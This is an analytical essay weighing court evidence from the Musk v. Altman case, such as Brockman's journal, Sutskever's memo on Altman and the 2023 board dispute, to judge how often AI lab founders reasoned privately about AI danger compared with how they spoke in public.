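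Nine days later Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he thought was hopelessly behind SpaceX and kept going because of Bezos's ego. The comparison makes sense if the only reason to build AI is to win. But a second-best AI lab could still find ways to make AI safer that the leader could use.

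### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal is a likely place to find any private worries he had about AI. He has kept one since 2010 and types it on his laptop to think through decisions. Cohen reports in *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court what audience he wrote it for, he answered "Myself". Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages, but only a small part has been quoted in public, nearly all of it from 2017.

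In the most famous entry, written during the negotiations with Musk, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a gap in the quotation, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

The judge dated this entry to September 2017. Sherwood News gave August 21, 2018, but the year must be wrong, because Musk had left by then. August 2017 is possible, since Cohen describes an entry from that month in which Brockman weighed money against the mission of benefiting humanity.

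Reaching $1 billion was ambitious but not absurd. A September 2017 proposal that Musk's money manager sent him would have given Musk 51.2% of the shares and Brockman, Altman and Sutskever 11.01% each. With that stake, Brockman would have become a billionaire once the company was worth about $9 billion, assuming no new investors reduced his share. By the time of the trial, his actual stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

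Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. At the trial, he testified that his financial interests came second to the nonprofit's mission, *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Brockman why, in that case, he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman said he had asked Altman how to donate, and that Altman had promised to get back to him. He also admitted that he had never given the $100,000 he pledged in a 2015 email asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for money.

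All this is consistent with Brockman wanting both the money and the mission. The entry also supports his and Sutskever's confession, in their email "Honest Thoughts", that money had been driving their decisions. But they offered in that email to give up their equity, so Brockman may have changed his mind within weeks about how much the money mattered.

In his November 6, 2017 entries, Brockman considered whether to keep the nonprofit. Over breakfast, he and Sutskever concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. Brockman also wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected any conversion to cause "a very nasty fight" and thought Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". After meeting Musk, he wrote that it would be wrong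 and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

Whether these lines show deceit depends partly on their order. Fortune (2026) placed the "lie" sentence after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it sound like a confession. In OpenAI's longer extract, the sentence comes before the notes of what Musk said, and Brockman then writes that their "statement must be" that they had concerns and wanted to see how much they could raise. In that order, he seems to be deciding what he couldn't honestly tell Musk, and this reading fits the published text better.

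The evidence doesn't completely clear Brockman. In September 2017 he and Altman told Musk through Zilis that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. If Brockman's own prediction about honesty is right, by November they still hadn't clearly told Musk that they now preferred something else. Within days of the November meeting, according to FindLaw, Brockman was considering a "flip to a for profit" and thinking how nice it would be to make "the billions". In late January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

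Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. She did not find that he had this intent. She was deciding whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge must interpret disputed evidence in favor of the side that wants the trial.

OpenAI says that Musk wanted the two men to commit formally to the nonprofit, and that they refused because they thought it would be deceptive to agree and then convert to a for-profit. It says Musk's staff knew they preferred a for-profit. It also printed lines that Musk's lawyers had left out, including one where Brockman preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla and another where Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out". OpenAI chose these lines to defend itself, but they show that Brockman was undecided.

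The notes that OpenAI published include Sutskever's suggestion, on the September 2017 call, that the mission could be to minimize existential risk by building "friendly AGI". But in the extracts that OpenAI and the judge quoted, Brockman never raises alignment or harm from AI. He comes nearest in a passage about Musk, which concerns AGI's importance rather than its danger. After Zilis told Brockman that Musk wouldn't risk his own money or give up on Mars, Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything". By OpenAI's account, Musk had said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman was testing whether Musk meant what he said about AGI by whether he would act on it, much as Musk had written in 2015 that action should follow belief.

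Brockman did raise moral questions in his journal, where he worried about lying to Musk, stealing from him and pushing him out. These worries were about treating a partner fairly, and they would have been the same in any other business.

OpenAI published no journal entry in which Brockman expresses such a worry, which is some evidence that the November 2017 entries contain nothing helpful about safety. It had good reason to publish one, since Brockman, its president, stood accused of putting money before the mission. Court rules usually stop people from using their own earlier statements to support themselves, but OpenAI could have put the entry on its website, where it printed other parts of the journal. The omission is weaker evidence about the hundreds of other pages, because Brockman had an obvious reason not to publish more of his private thoughts than he had to. Cohen's description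 of the August entry suggests that Brockman did think about the mission, though not necessarily about danger.

### Leading in order to make AI safe

One could argue that money, chips and staff were all means to safety, because a lab has to be among the leaders to make AI safe. On this view, every message about catching Google was indirectly about safety. The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 says OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

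There is a good case for this, because researchers can't test safety methods on advanced systems they don't have, and governments and other labs are more likely to listen to a leader. It would also explain why the founders seldom mentioned safety, since they could discuss the resources they needed without restating what those resources were for. But a full list of those needs would include people working on safety, and Sutskever's list of what building safe AGI required had none.

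The defense also depends on OpenAI's chance of winning. Suppose that Google would build AGI first if OpenAI didn't exist, with a chance *g* of catastrophe. If OpenAI joins the race, it wins with probability *p*, and its own AGI has a lower chance *o* of catastrophe. Competition also makes Google hurry, which adds *h* to Google's risk. Joining then reduces the total risk only if

*h* < *p*(*g* − *o*) / (1 − *p*)

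If *g* is 10% and *o* is 5%, both invented figures, a lab with an even chance of winning does some good as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to Google's risk. A lab with a 10% chance can add only about half a point. So a weak competitor may be worse than none, because it makes the leader hurry and probably loses anyway.

This gives Musk's "billions per year immediately or forget it" a better justification than the one he gave. If a lab can contribute only by winning, it should either raise enough money to have a real chance or stay out. But Musk based his argument on a comparison with Blue Origin, not on the danger of making Google hurry. The premise that only winning helps also conflicts with the Charter draft, which counted OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI.

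To support the instrumental defense, the private messages would need to supply what the founders mostly left out:

- **Why Google would be less careful.** The messages say a lot about Google's power and Hassabis's character, but not about Google's safety practices. Musk gave a reason later, in a television interview that a commenter quotes beneath *OpenAI Email Archives*. He said OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. That would fill the gap, but he said it in public, years afterwards.
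- **What OpenAI would do with a lead.** A founder could have written that a year's head start would leave six months for testing. No one did.
- **What share of the new resources would go to safety.** Sutskever gave exact numbers for chips and staff, but none for this.
- **Whether competition would make Google hurry.** The same commenter argues that OpenAI dramatically heated up a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition.

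On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was planning "to go to war" over its staff. This was an early sign that Google would respond to competition, and might do so by moving faster, but Altman treated it as a reason to raise salaries.

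## Later messages and founders of other companies

By 2022 other labs were trying to catch up with OpenAI, and its founders had new rivals to worry about besides Google. The evidence in Musk's lawsuit includes some messages the founders sent each other that year. These partly fill a gap in the email archive, which has no messages solely among Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Heath printed extracts from two of these conversations in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, and neither extract mentions a danger from AI.

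In October 2022 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed Reid Hoffman, who had covered OpenAI's shortfall in 2017 and had since co-founded a competing lab, Inflection. Sutskever felt betrayed. Altman listed points for and against Hoffman, who had backed OpenAI when no one else would but whom Altman thought too keen on status. Altman also thought OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for "a soft promise" not to fund competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, at an upcoming meeting whether he would invest in OpenAI on a similar condition.

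They could have defended this on safety grounds. OpenAI's Charter warned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for precautions, and keeping money from competitors is one way to reduce the number of companies racing. Nobody in the extract makes that argument, and a founder who only wanted OpenAI to win would have asked for the same promise.

The other conversation was about Stability AI, a lab that gave its models away. Sutskever told Mira Murati, who was or would soon be OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". In January 2016 he had wanted OpenAI to share less as AI got closer, in case someone unscrupulous used what it published, but now he worried that it wasn't using open releases aggressively enough against a rival. He may have thought the model in question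 was harmless, which would reconcile the two positions, but he didn't say so. Murati also wanted to keep OpenAI's lead, though she objected to rushing a model out "at any cost" because Stability was about to release a similar one. She said this didn't fit her motivations, and she didn't name any danger either.

### What Altman told Musk

In his messages to Musk after 2019, Altman mostly defended taking Microsoft's money. In October 2020 he wrote that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was the way to get them with the least compromise. He meant compromise over who could release OpenAI's work. Musk replied that being hypocritical, or at least appearing to be, was not a winning approach, and that OpenAI should change its name.

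Two years later Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". Altman drafted a reply and sent it to Zilis for comment. The draft, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, defends the capped-profit structure as the only way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity", and adds that it "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". This last point is a real argument, because investors who stand to lose a fortune will press a company to release its product, and a board that can cancel their equity can ignore them.

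Altman told Zilis at 10:50 that he had sent his reply. But the version Musk received, as The Verge quotes it from the trial exhibit, no longer includes the clause about safety. It goes straight from the capped-profit structure to Altman's lack of equity. Altman had reworded other parts too, so he probably revised the whole message. Zilis had nothing to do with the cut because she was asleep.

Altman may only have been shortening a long text. Still, he kept the points about capital, humanity and his own lack of equity and cut the one about safety, so he evidently didn't think the safety point was what would persuade Musk. The draft is graded as an argument in the count because Altman did write it. It is also the only private message by a founder in the archive after January 2018 that reasons from danger, though that reasoning apparently never reached Musk.

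In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Altman told Musk, "his hero", that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. He thought OpenAI had made sure that nobody was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI", which he believed they both considered critical. Musk apologized for being hurtful but said that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed and asked what OpenAI should do differently, but said he didn't see how attacks on Twitter helped the fate of civilization.

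Musk's line counts as an argument under the four grades because he offered it as his reason for criticizing OpenAI, but it is a very weak one. He didn't say what threatened civilization or what OpenAI should change, and the published exchange contains no answer to Altman's question. A text he sent that May suggests what he was thinking about. He was arranging for his lawyer to inspect OpenAI's documents, and one of his concerns was that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

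The fear of one party controlling AGI had outlasted the 2017 negotiations, and each man now presented himself as opposing such control. Altman said he had prevented it, and Musk suspected Altman of having sold it to Microsoft. At the trial, according to Bloomberg, Altman said that in his opinion Musk's attacks were "jealousy", and that Musk was trying to beat OpenAI down while starting a competitor. Musk did found xAI in the year of the attacks, but he had been writing about his fear that one party would control AGI since at least 2016, so jealousy can't be the whole explanation.

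### The complaint against Altman

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman in 2023 for OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board fired Altman that November. Sutskever testified about the memo on October 1, 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces parts of his testimony. The description of the memo below relies on the lines and headings that lawyers read aloud in the deposition, and Sutskever's reasons for writing it are as he recalled them two years later.

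The memo's first page accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. According to Fortune (2026), the memo described a resulting loss of trust and productivity. One section is titled "Pitting People Against Each Other", and another alleges "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. A third describes Altman giving Sutskever and a colleague conflicting accounts of how he would run the company. These are all complaints about bad management that employees could make in any industry.

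One heading, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", does touch on safety. The DSB was the internal board that reviewed new models for safety before release, and Jason Kwon was a senior OpenAI lawyer. The allegation was that Altman had misreported to Murati Kwon's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Murati made the same allegation in her testimony.

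This item gets only the lowest grade, word only, because Sutskever put it under the heading of lying. The complaint would be much the same if Altman had misquoted a lawyer about taxes. In the deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Someone mainly worried about an unreviewed model would have wanted to find out, though Sutskever may have known in 2023 and forgotten. He had never asked Kwon. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had "fully believed" what she told him.

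The memo's purpose partly explains its contents. D'Angelo had probably asked for it, and the directors wanted screenshots. A screenshot can show that Altman told two people different things, but it can hardly show that a model is dangerous. Still, at least two of the memo's three readers wanted more attention to safety on the board, so a safety argument would have helped Sutskever's case. Few of the lines we have are about safety, which is moderate evidence that dishonesty was his main complaint. The evidence isn't stronger because lawyers for the two sides picked those lines.

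Toner and McCauley gave safety more weight in their depositions. McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the firing:

| Alleged incident | Altman misled someone or kept something back | Concerns safety review or expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dragging his feet on adding an AI safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
| Saying the safety board had approved all three enhancements to GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
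| Not disclosing a GPT-4 test in India that had skipped safety review | Yes | Yes |
| Not telling the board before ChatGPT's release | Yes | No |
| Claiming that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board | Yes | No |
| Claiming the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need safety review | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six incidents concern honesty or disclosure, and four concern safety, with three in both groups. The lawyer supplied the list and McCauley mostly answered "Yes", so the choice of incidents may be more his than hers. The ChatGPT incident could also count as a safety concern if a board should review such a product before its public release.

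Other complaints had nothing to do with safety. Toner said Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company sold access to other labs' models, but the board had already agreed that only training rival models would disqualify a director. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had started supervising them more actively. The directors also learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, a fact he hadn't told them.

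Toner's descriptions of the firing have varied. Fortune (2023) reported her telling *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that it was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety. By May 2024 she was saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, according to Fortune (2024). These statements can both be true, because a director who can't believe what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews has both a trust problem and a safety problem. Altman himself had proposed a board as the "second key" for dangerous releases in 2015, but a board can't serve that purpose if the chief executive misreports the risks to it.

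But that argument only shows that the board couldn't check. In the published testimony, neither woman says that GPT-4 Turbo or the version tested in India was dangerous. The review may also have had little value. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson and colleagues' report from the courtroom.

The dispute over adding a safety expert to the board comes closer to a disagreement about substance. The board considered four people who work on AI safety: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding such an expert, and that he generally proposed candidates with a commercial startup background. This is one of the few cases that show a founder facing a choice between safety expertise and something else. However, the evidence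 is one opponent's memory, and the published extracts don't include Altman's reasons.

### What Sutskever was willing to lose

Sutskever connected Altman's character to AGI in conversation. According to Fortune (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reported him saying in 2023 that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI". With that remark, his complaint about management becomes safety reasoning, at least if fear of concentrated power counts. A reader of the memo lines read aloud in 2025 wouldn't guess that he had said this, which shows how much a memo can leave out.

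When he voted to fire Altman, his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, judging by a text from an OpenAI executive that weekend. He testified that he wasn't concerned about losing them. If the $4 billion figure is right, the vote was a bigger financial risk than anything in the earlier emails, but the main reason he gave the directors in writing was Altman's lying.

Within days Sutskever had changed his mind and supported Altman's return, because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise. At a meeting that week, the executives told the board that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, a director but not a founder, answered that it would be consistent. No one else in this account proposed giving up as much. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely"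 no.

Sutskever also opposed a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. The weekend after the firing, Anthropic's leaders discussed combining the two companies and taking over the leadership. The other directors were much more open to it than Sutskever was. Asked why he objected, he said, "I just didn't want to," and he gave no safety reason for or against the merger. The talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. OpenAI's Charter had promised that the company would stop competing with a careful project about to reach AGI first. Nobody has shown that Anthropic was in that position, so the promise probably didn't apply, but the merger raised the same question of whether OpenAI would give up its independence to avoid a race.

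When Musk's lawyer asked Ilya Sutskever about the purpose of his new company, Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever said it was "to do a new and different kind of research" and didn't mention safety. Witnesses have reason to keep their answers short, so little can be inferred from the omission.

In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that no structure should let one person become a dictator. By 2025, Sutskever sounded resigned about who should control AGI. He expected that whoever ended up in charge would most likely be very good at getting power, and he compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, but that it was worth trying.

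Sutskever sent the memo to the directors as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, but it survived and became an exhibit at his deposition. He had also written a similar memo criticizing Brockman. His lawyers have a copy, but when Musk's lawyer complained that he hadn't received it, Sutskever's lawyer replied that nobody had asked. Both facts weaken any inference that a founder didn't care about a subject in these years because it is missing from the available record. The founder might have written about it in a disappearing message or in a document that nobody requested.

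### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left in 2020, and then founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and others. He kept private notes about his time at OpenAI, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on for a *New Yorker* investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarized the investigation. Tech Brew quotes one line from the notes: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

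That single sentence contains no safety reasoning, but two reporters picked it for an article about whether people can trust Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the host introduces the 2023 firing as the reporters' key to understanding Altman. They would have had no use for a page on how to train a model safely. The line is good evidence that Amodei blamed Altman personally, but it tells us almost nothing about what else worried him.

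Amodei also seems to have wanted power at OpenAI. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know the exact conditions, though he thought they were unfair. Amodei might have wanted control of research to make it safer, and Musk had said something similar about himself in 2017, but the lines from the memo don't give Amodei's reason.

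There is more to work with in the message that Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff in July 2025, about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him conceding that the money would "enrich dictators". The principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success", he wrote, was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He called this a real downside and said he wasn't thrilled about it. Put together from the several reports, his argument goes roughly like this:

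1. Staying at the frontier of AI takes enormous amounts of capital.
2. The Gulf states have $100 billion or more to invest, a figure that Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* takes from the message, and doing without it would make it harder for Anthropic to keep up.
3. An investment that is narrow and purely financial, as The American Bazaar describes the plan, gives the investors no control over the technology.
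4. The benefit to Anthropic therefore outweighs the harm of making dictators richer.

This is a safety argument only with the added premise that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The quoted passages assume this without argument, much as Sutskever's 2017 shopping list did. Amodei had made a similar argument in public, that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. If he is right, a dictator's money could even help them do so, as long as it bought no influence.

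The problem is premise 3. An investor with no votes can still decline to join the next round, and a company that can't stay at the frontier without his money will hesitate to displease him. The earlier question about OpenAI also applies, because a better-funded Anthropic gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

Amodei doesn't cite a danger from AI as a reason for anything in the quoted sentences, so they don't earn the message a grade. Brockman and Altman described sacrifices in which OpenAI would give up a lead or its investors' money to avoid a disaster. If anything, Amodei was making the opposite sacrifice, giving up a scruple to keep Anthropic's place in the race. The company had acted on that scruple before, when it reportedly turned down Saudi money.

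Amodei was franker about the downsides than the OpenAI founders usually were, and wrote that he really wished Anthropic weren't in this position. But he was writing to a whole company, many of whose staff had presumably joined because of its reputation for caution, so he had good reason to sound reluctant. The fair comparison is with Altman's 2019 draft announcement of the capped-profit company, because both men were explaining a deal with investors to people who might think it a betrayal. Altman included a section on safety and promised that the mission comes first, whereas the quoted parts of Amodei's message contain an apology instead. This doesn't show that Altman was more safety-minded, since he was writing for the public and lawyers would have read every line.

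The message leaked, as did another that Amodei wrote in anger in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", which cut it off from military work. The Information revealed that he had sent staff a 1,600-word memo about the dispute, harshly criticizing OpenAI and Altman. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", according to Fortune (2026), and later apologized for the tone, saying he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it didn't reflect his considered views.

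Anthropic's refusal is a better example of a sacrifice than anything in the 85 archived messages because it lost the company business. But the danger Anthropic was avoiding was misuse by a government, not a system escaping control. We know about the refusal from Anthropic's public actions. The parts of the memo that made news were about a rival's honesty, which Sutskever and the directors had also complained about.

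### DeepMind and xAI

Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI, so the evidence mostly shows DeepMind's founders as other people described them. In a December 2018 email, Musk described one man as holding humanity's future. The archive blacks out the name, but the trial copy shows that it was Hassabis. Three years earlier, Musk had suggested calling OpenAI "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". These remarks are evidence of what Musk feared, but they provide little evidence of how Hassabis thought.

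In his January 2016 email, Hassabis argues in his own words against open-sourcing AI. But he was writing to a competitor about the competitor's policy, and following his advice would have required no sacrifice from DeepMind. OpenAI's founders also wrote most eloquently about danger when they wanted to restrain someone else. A fair test of Hassabis would be a message in which he argued for slowing down DeepMind.

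The evidence for xAI is Musk's own writing since 2023, and hardly any of it concerns how to build AI safely. In his text about Microsoft's "de facto control", he was worried about another company. In March 2026 he predicted in a public post that Tesla would build AGI and would probably be the first to build a humanoid version. Ten years earlier, when he asked Nvidia for a supercomputer, he had at least said he hoped he wasn't paving the road to hell. We can't tell from the 2026 post whether Musk had stopped worrying or just didn't mention it, because people rarely reason carefully in social media boasts, and the lawyers had little reason to collect xAI's internal messages about safety.

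## The argument that safety was a public justification

One explanation for how seldom the founders reasoned about danger in private is that they mainly used safety to persuade other people. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The founders publicly gave the danger of AI as a reason for creating OpenAI.
2. Danger seldom comes up in the private messages where they made decisions.
3. If it had seriously worried them, it would have come up there.
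4. In private, they valued talk of safety for what it brought them, such as staff, money and goodwill.
5. So safety served mainly as a justification and did little to guide what they did.

Safety could have been a public justification without anyone lying, because a founder could believe in the danger and still make his decisions for other reasons. A stronger version of the argument is that the founders didn't believe what they were saying, but that accusation needs better evidence.

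### Who makes the argument

The journalist Karen Hao comes close to this argument in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book on OpenAI, which draws on interviews with more than 260 people. She told Big Think that she used to think OpenAI had started with good intentions and gone wrong later. She now thinks that Musk and Altman had an "egotistical motive" from the beginning, that they wanted to dominate AI in Google's place, and that they came up with "a really good story" about why this was right. A review of the book in The Nation (2025) says she argues that OpenAI uses altruistic and utopian rhetoric as this kind of justification, though the rhetoric it mentions is about future abundance rather than danger.

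Hao thinks some of the fear is real. She had assumed that talk of AI destroying or saving the world was just a way to consolidate power, until she interviewed people whose voices trembled as they described the prospect of AI killing their families. She compares them to mythmakers who came to believe their own myths. She also changed her mind about OpenAI's initial decision in 2019 not to release its language model GPT-2 in full. Many outside experts dismissed the company's warnings as a publicity stunt, but Hao eventually concluded that the staff leading the effort were truly afraid and wanted more time to make their models safer.

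Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman with Ronan Farrow, told WNYC Studios that Altman, unusually for a technology executive, said what he was building was so frightening that governments ought to regulate him. Marantz thinks this pitch worked well on the public and even better on recruits, because many of the researchers Altman needed were also frightened. According to Marantz, Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to work for "the good guys". Farrow added that Altman had offered Musk a lab that would be willing to slow down for safety. Altman makes no such offer in his 2015 emails in the archive, though he may have made it in person.

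The 2026 trial convinced some observers that the founders' motives were worse than they had claimed. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) described how the leaders of the big labs had often "pitched themselves" as safer and less greedy than earlier technology executives. After the verdict, Anthony Aguirre asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this, and said, "It's power." Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, whereas Hao thinks predictions of extinction distract people from real problems. Both distrust the founders for similar reasons, so the argument about motives doesn't depend on whether the danger is real.

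### What the founders wrote for outsiders

Six of the 85 messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain text that a founder was drafting for the public. Four of these six drafts cite a danger from AI as a reason for something, compared with six of the other 79 messages (8%). Including fear of concentrated power raises the counts to all six drafts and nine of the other 79 messages (11%).

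That big gap is the best evidence for the public-justification reading, but it comes from comparing statements of purpose with emails about salaries, chips and meeting times. A fairer comparison is with private messages in which a founder explained what the lab was for. A rough selection also gives six of these: Altman's first email and his June 2015 plan, Sutskever's explanation of the "Open" in OpenAI, his July 2017 list, "Honest Thoughts", and Brockman's long email of January 2018. In three of them the founder reasons from danger, and with numbers this small, three out of six is about the same as four out of six.

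If the founders had made up their fears for the public, those fears shouldn't appear in their private correspondence before they appear in their public statements.

| Text for the public | Reason it contains | Earlier private message with a similar idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch drafts, Dec 8, 2015 | Nobody should concentrate AI's power | Altman, June 2015: distributed AI "seems the safest" |
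| Answers for *Wired*, Mar 21, 2016 | OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology | Sutskever, January 2016: share less as AI gets closer |
| Reply for the *New York Times*, Apr 27, 2016 | AI can turn bad, and no one company or person should control it | Musk, November 2015 and February 2016: "existential threat", "one mind to rule the world" |
| Charter draft, Apr 2, 2018 | OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that was ahead | Brockman, January 2018: no "down-to-the-wire race" |
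| Capped-profit draft, Mar 6, 2019 | AI might pursue goals that its operator misspecified | None this specific |

Most of the reasons the founders gave in public had already appeared in their private messages, sometimes only a few weeks earlier. The exception is alignment, which they described more clearly in a public announcement than in any private message in the archive.

#### The launch, December 2015

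On November 22 Brockman told Musk that the launch post should mostly appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He wanted to shift the conversation toward "humanity winning" rather than any one company, and he thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted to aim more at the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", with a more detailed version for recruits.

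On December 8 Musk sent Altman opening paragraphs he had written for the release. He thought everyone would read the opening and the press would quote it. He wrote that the "whole point" of the release was to attract top talent, and that he wasn't sure Brockman totally got that. Altman sent back a revision an hour later.

This shows Musk using moral language to recruit, but neither man mentioned safety in his draft. They wrote about benefiting humanity, being free of the need to make money, and spreading AI's power widely. Musk wanted to ensure this power was "not overly concentrated", and Altman didn't want it in the hands of the few. The founders left out even this fear of concentration in the opening that OpenAI (2015) published three days later, writing only that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

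The published post does not contain the word "safe", but below the opening the founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". If they had been using danger to recruit people, they would have put that sentence in the opening, the part Musk expected people to read. So the first step of the argument is only partly true of the launch, when the main reason the founders gave publicly was that a nonprofit would share the benefits.

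The founders used the mission to make up for lower salaries. In both drafts, they admitted that the pay was lower than others would offer, then said they hoped the goal and the structure mattered most "to the best in the field". In the published version, they kept the hope but replaced the admission about pay with a remark that the work was difficult. That same morning, Altman asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay.

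#### Two answers for journalists, 2016

Brockman's *Wired* answers followed the plan Sutskever had set out privately eleven weeks earlier, but dropped recruitment as a reason for openness. Leaving out this self-interested reason made OpenAI look better. Brockman did not add the danger, which was already in the private plan.

Brockman also avoided exaggerating when the fact checker asked whether OpenAI believed that putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was "humanity's best chance" against a malicious system. He called it the most promising path and added, "I wouldn't claim we have all the answers". He asked whether Musk would say the same, and Musk replied "Sounds good".

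Musk wrote his April 2016 reply to Zuckerberg for the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd. His example of AI turning bad was a Microsoft chatbot that had recently become "incredibly negative". The chatbot had embarrassed Microsoft without threatening anybody, so it was a poor illustration of extinction risk, but it was recent and familiar, which suited a newspaper.

Musk ended by presenting OpenAI as the answer to the problem. That same month he admitted to Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI might be paving the road to hell. He was more confident in public than in private, as the argument predicts, but the worry he left out in public was about safety. Journalists had also asked both men about danger, so it isn't surprising that they talked about it.

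#### The Charter, April 2018

Altman sent Musk the draft Charter and said OpenAI planned to release it the following week. Musk answered "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. He had already left the board by then, and Altman was offering him a last look at a nearly finished text, so the short answer is weak evidence of how much Musk cared about safety.

One line in the draft does fit the argument that safety was a public justification. Altman wrote that "safety and security concerns" would probably reduce how much OpenAI published. Two months earlier, Karpathy had warned Musk that open research was helping Google for free. OpenAI could therefore later cite safety as a respectable reason for secrecy that would also help it commercially. Sutskever had made the same prediction in private in 2016, which suggests that the reason was sincere, though it was still convenient.

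The promise to stop competing is harder to explain as advertising, because it was a strange thing to tell investors and ambitious recruits. OpenAI published it essentially word for word, including the suggestion that it would typically apply when another project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI could easily avoid keeping the promise, though, because it would decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and would work out the details case by case. How much the founders risked by making the promise also depended on how soon they expected AGI. Someone who privately doubted that anyone would build it soon would have risked almost nothing. If the founders believed Sutskever's 2017 forecast, which put AGI as little as six years away, they were risking the whole company.

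#### The capped-profit company, March 2019

OpenAI changed the announcement in several ways between the draft that Altman sent Musk on March 6 and the version that OpenAI (2019) published five days later:

- The draft's section on safety began with concern about AGI. The published section begins with excitement about solving "planetary-scale problems" and then turns to the concern.
- In the draft, the founders wrote that they had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but were afraid this would mean giving up the mission. They replaced this with a remark that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.
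- The draft mentioned that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting" income, such as licensing, before it had created safe AGI. The published version leaves this out.

The last change supports the public-justification reading. Readers of the published version would have thought that OpenAI hoped to put off the question of how to make money until it had built safe AGI. Four months later, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its pre-AGI technology. The founders had been franker about this in the draft.

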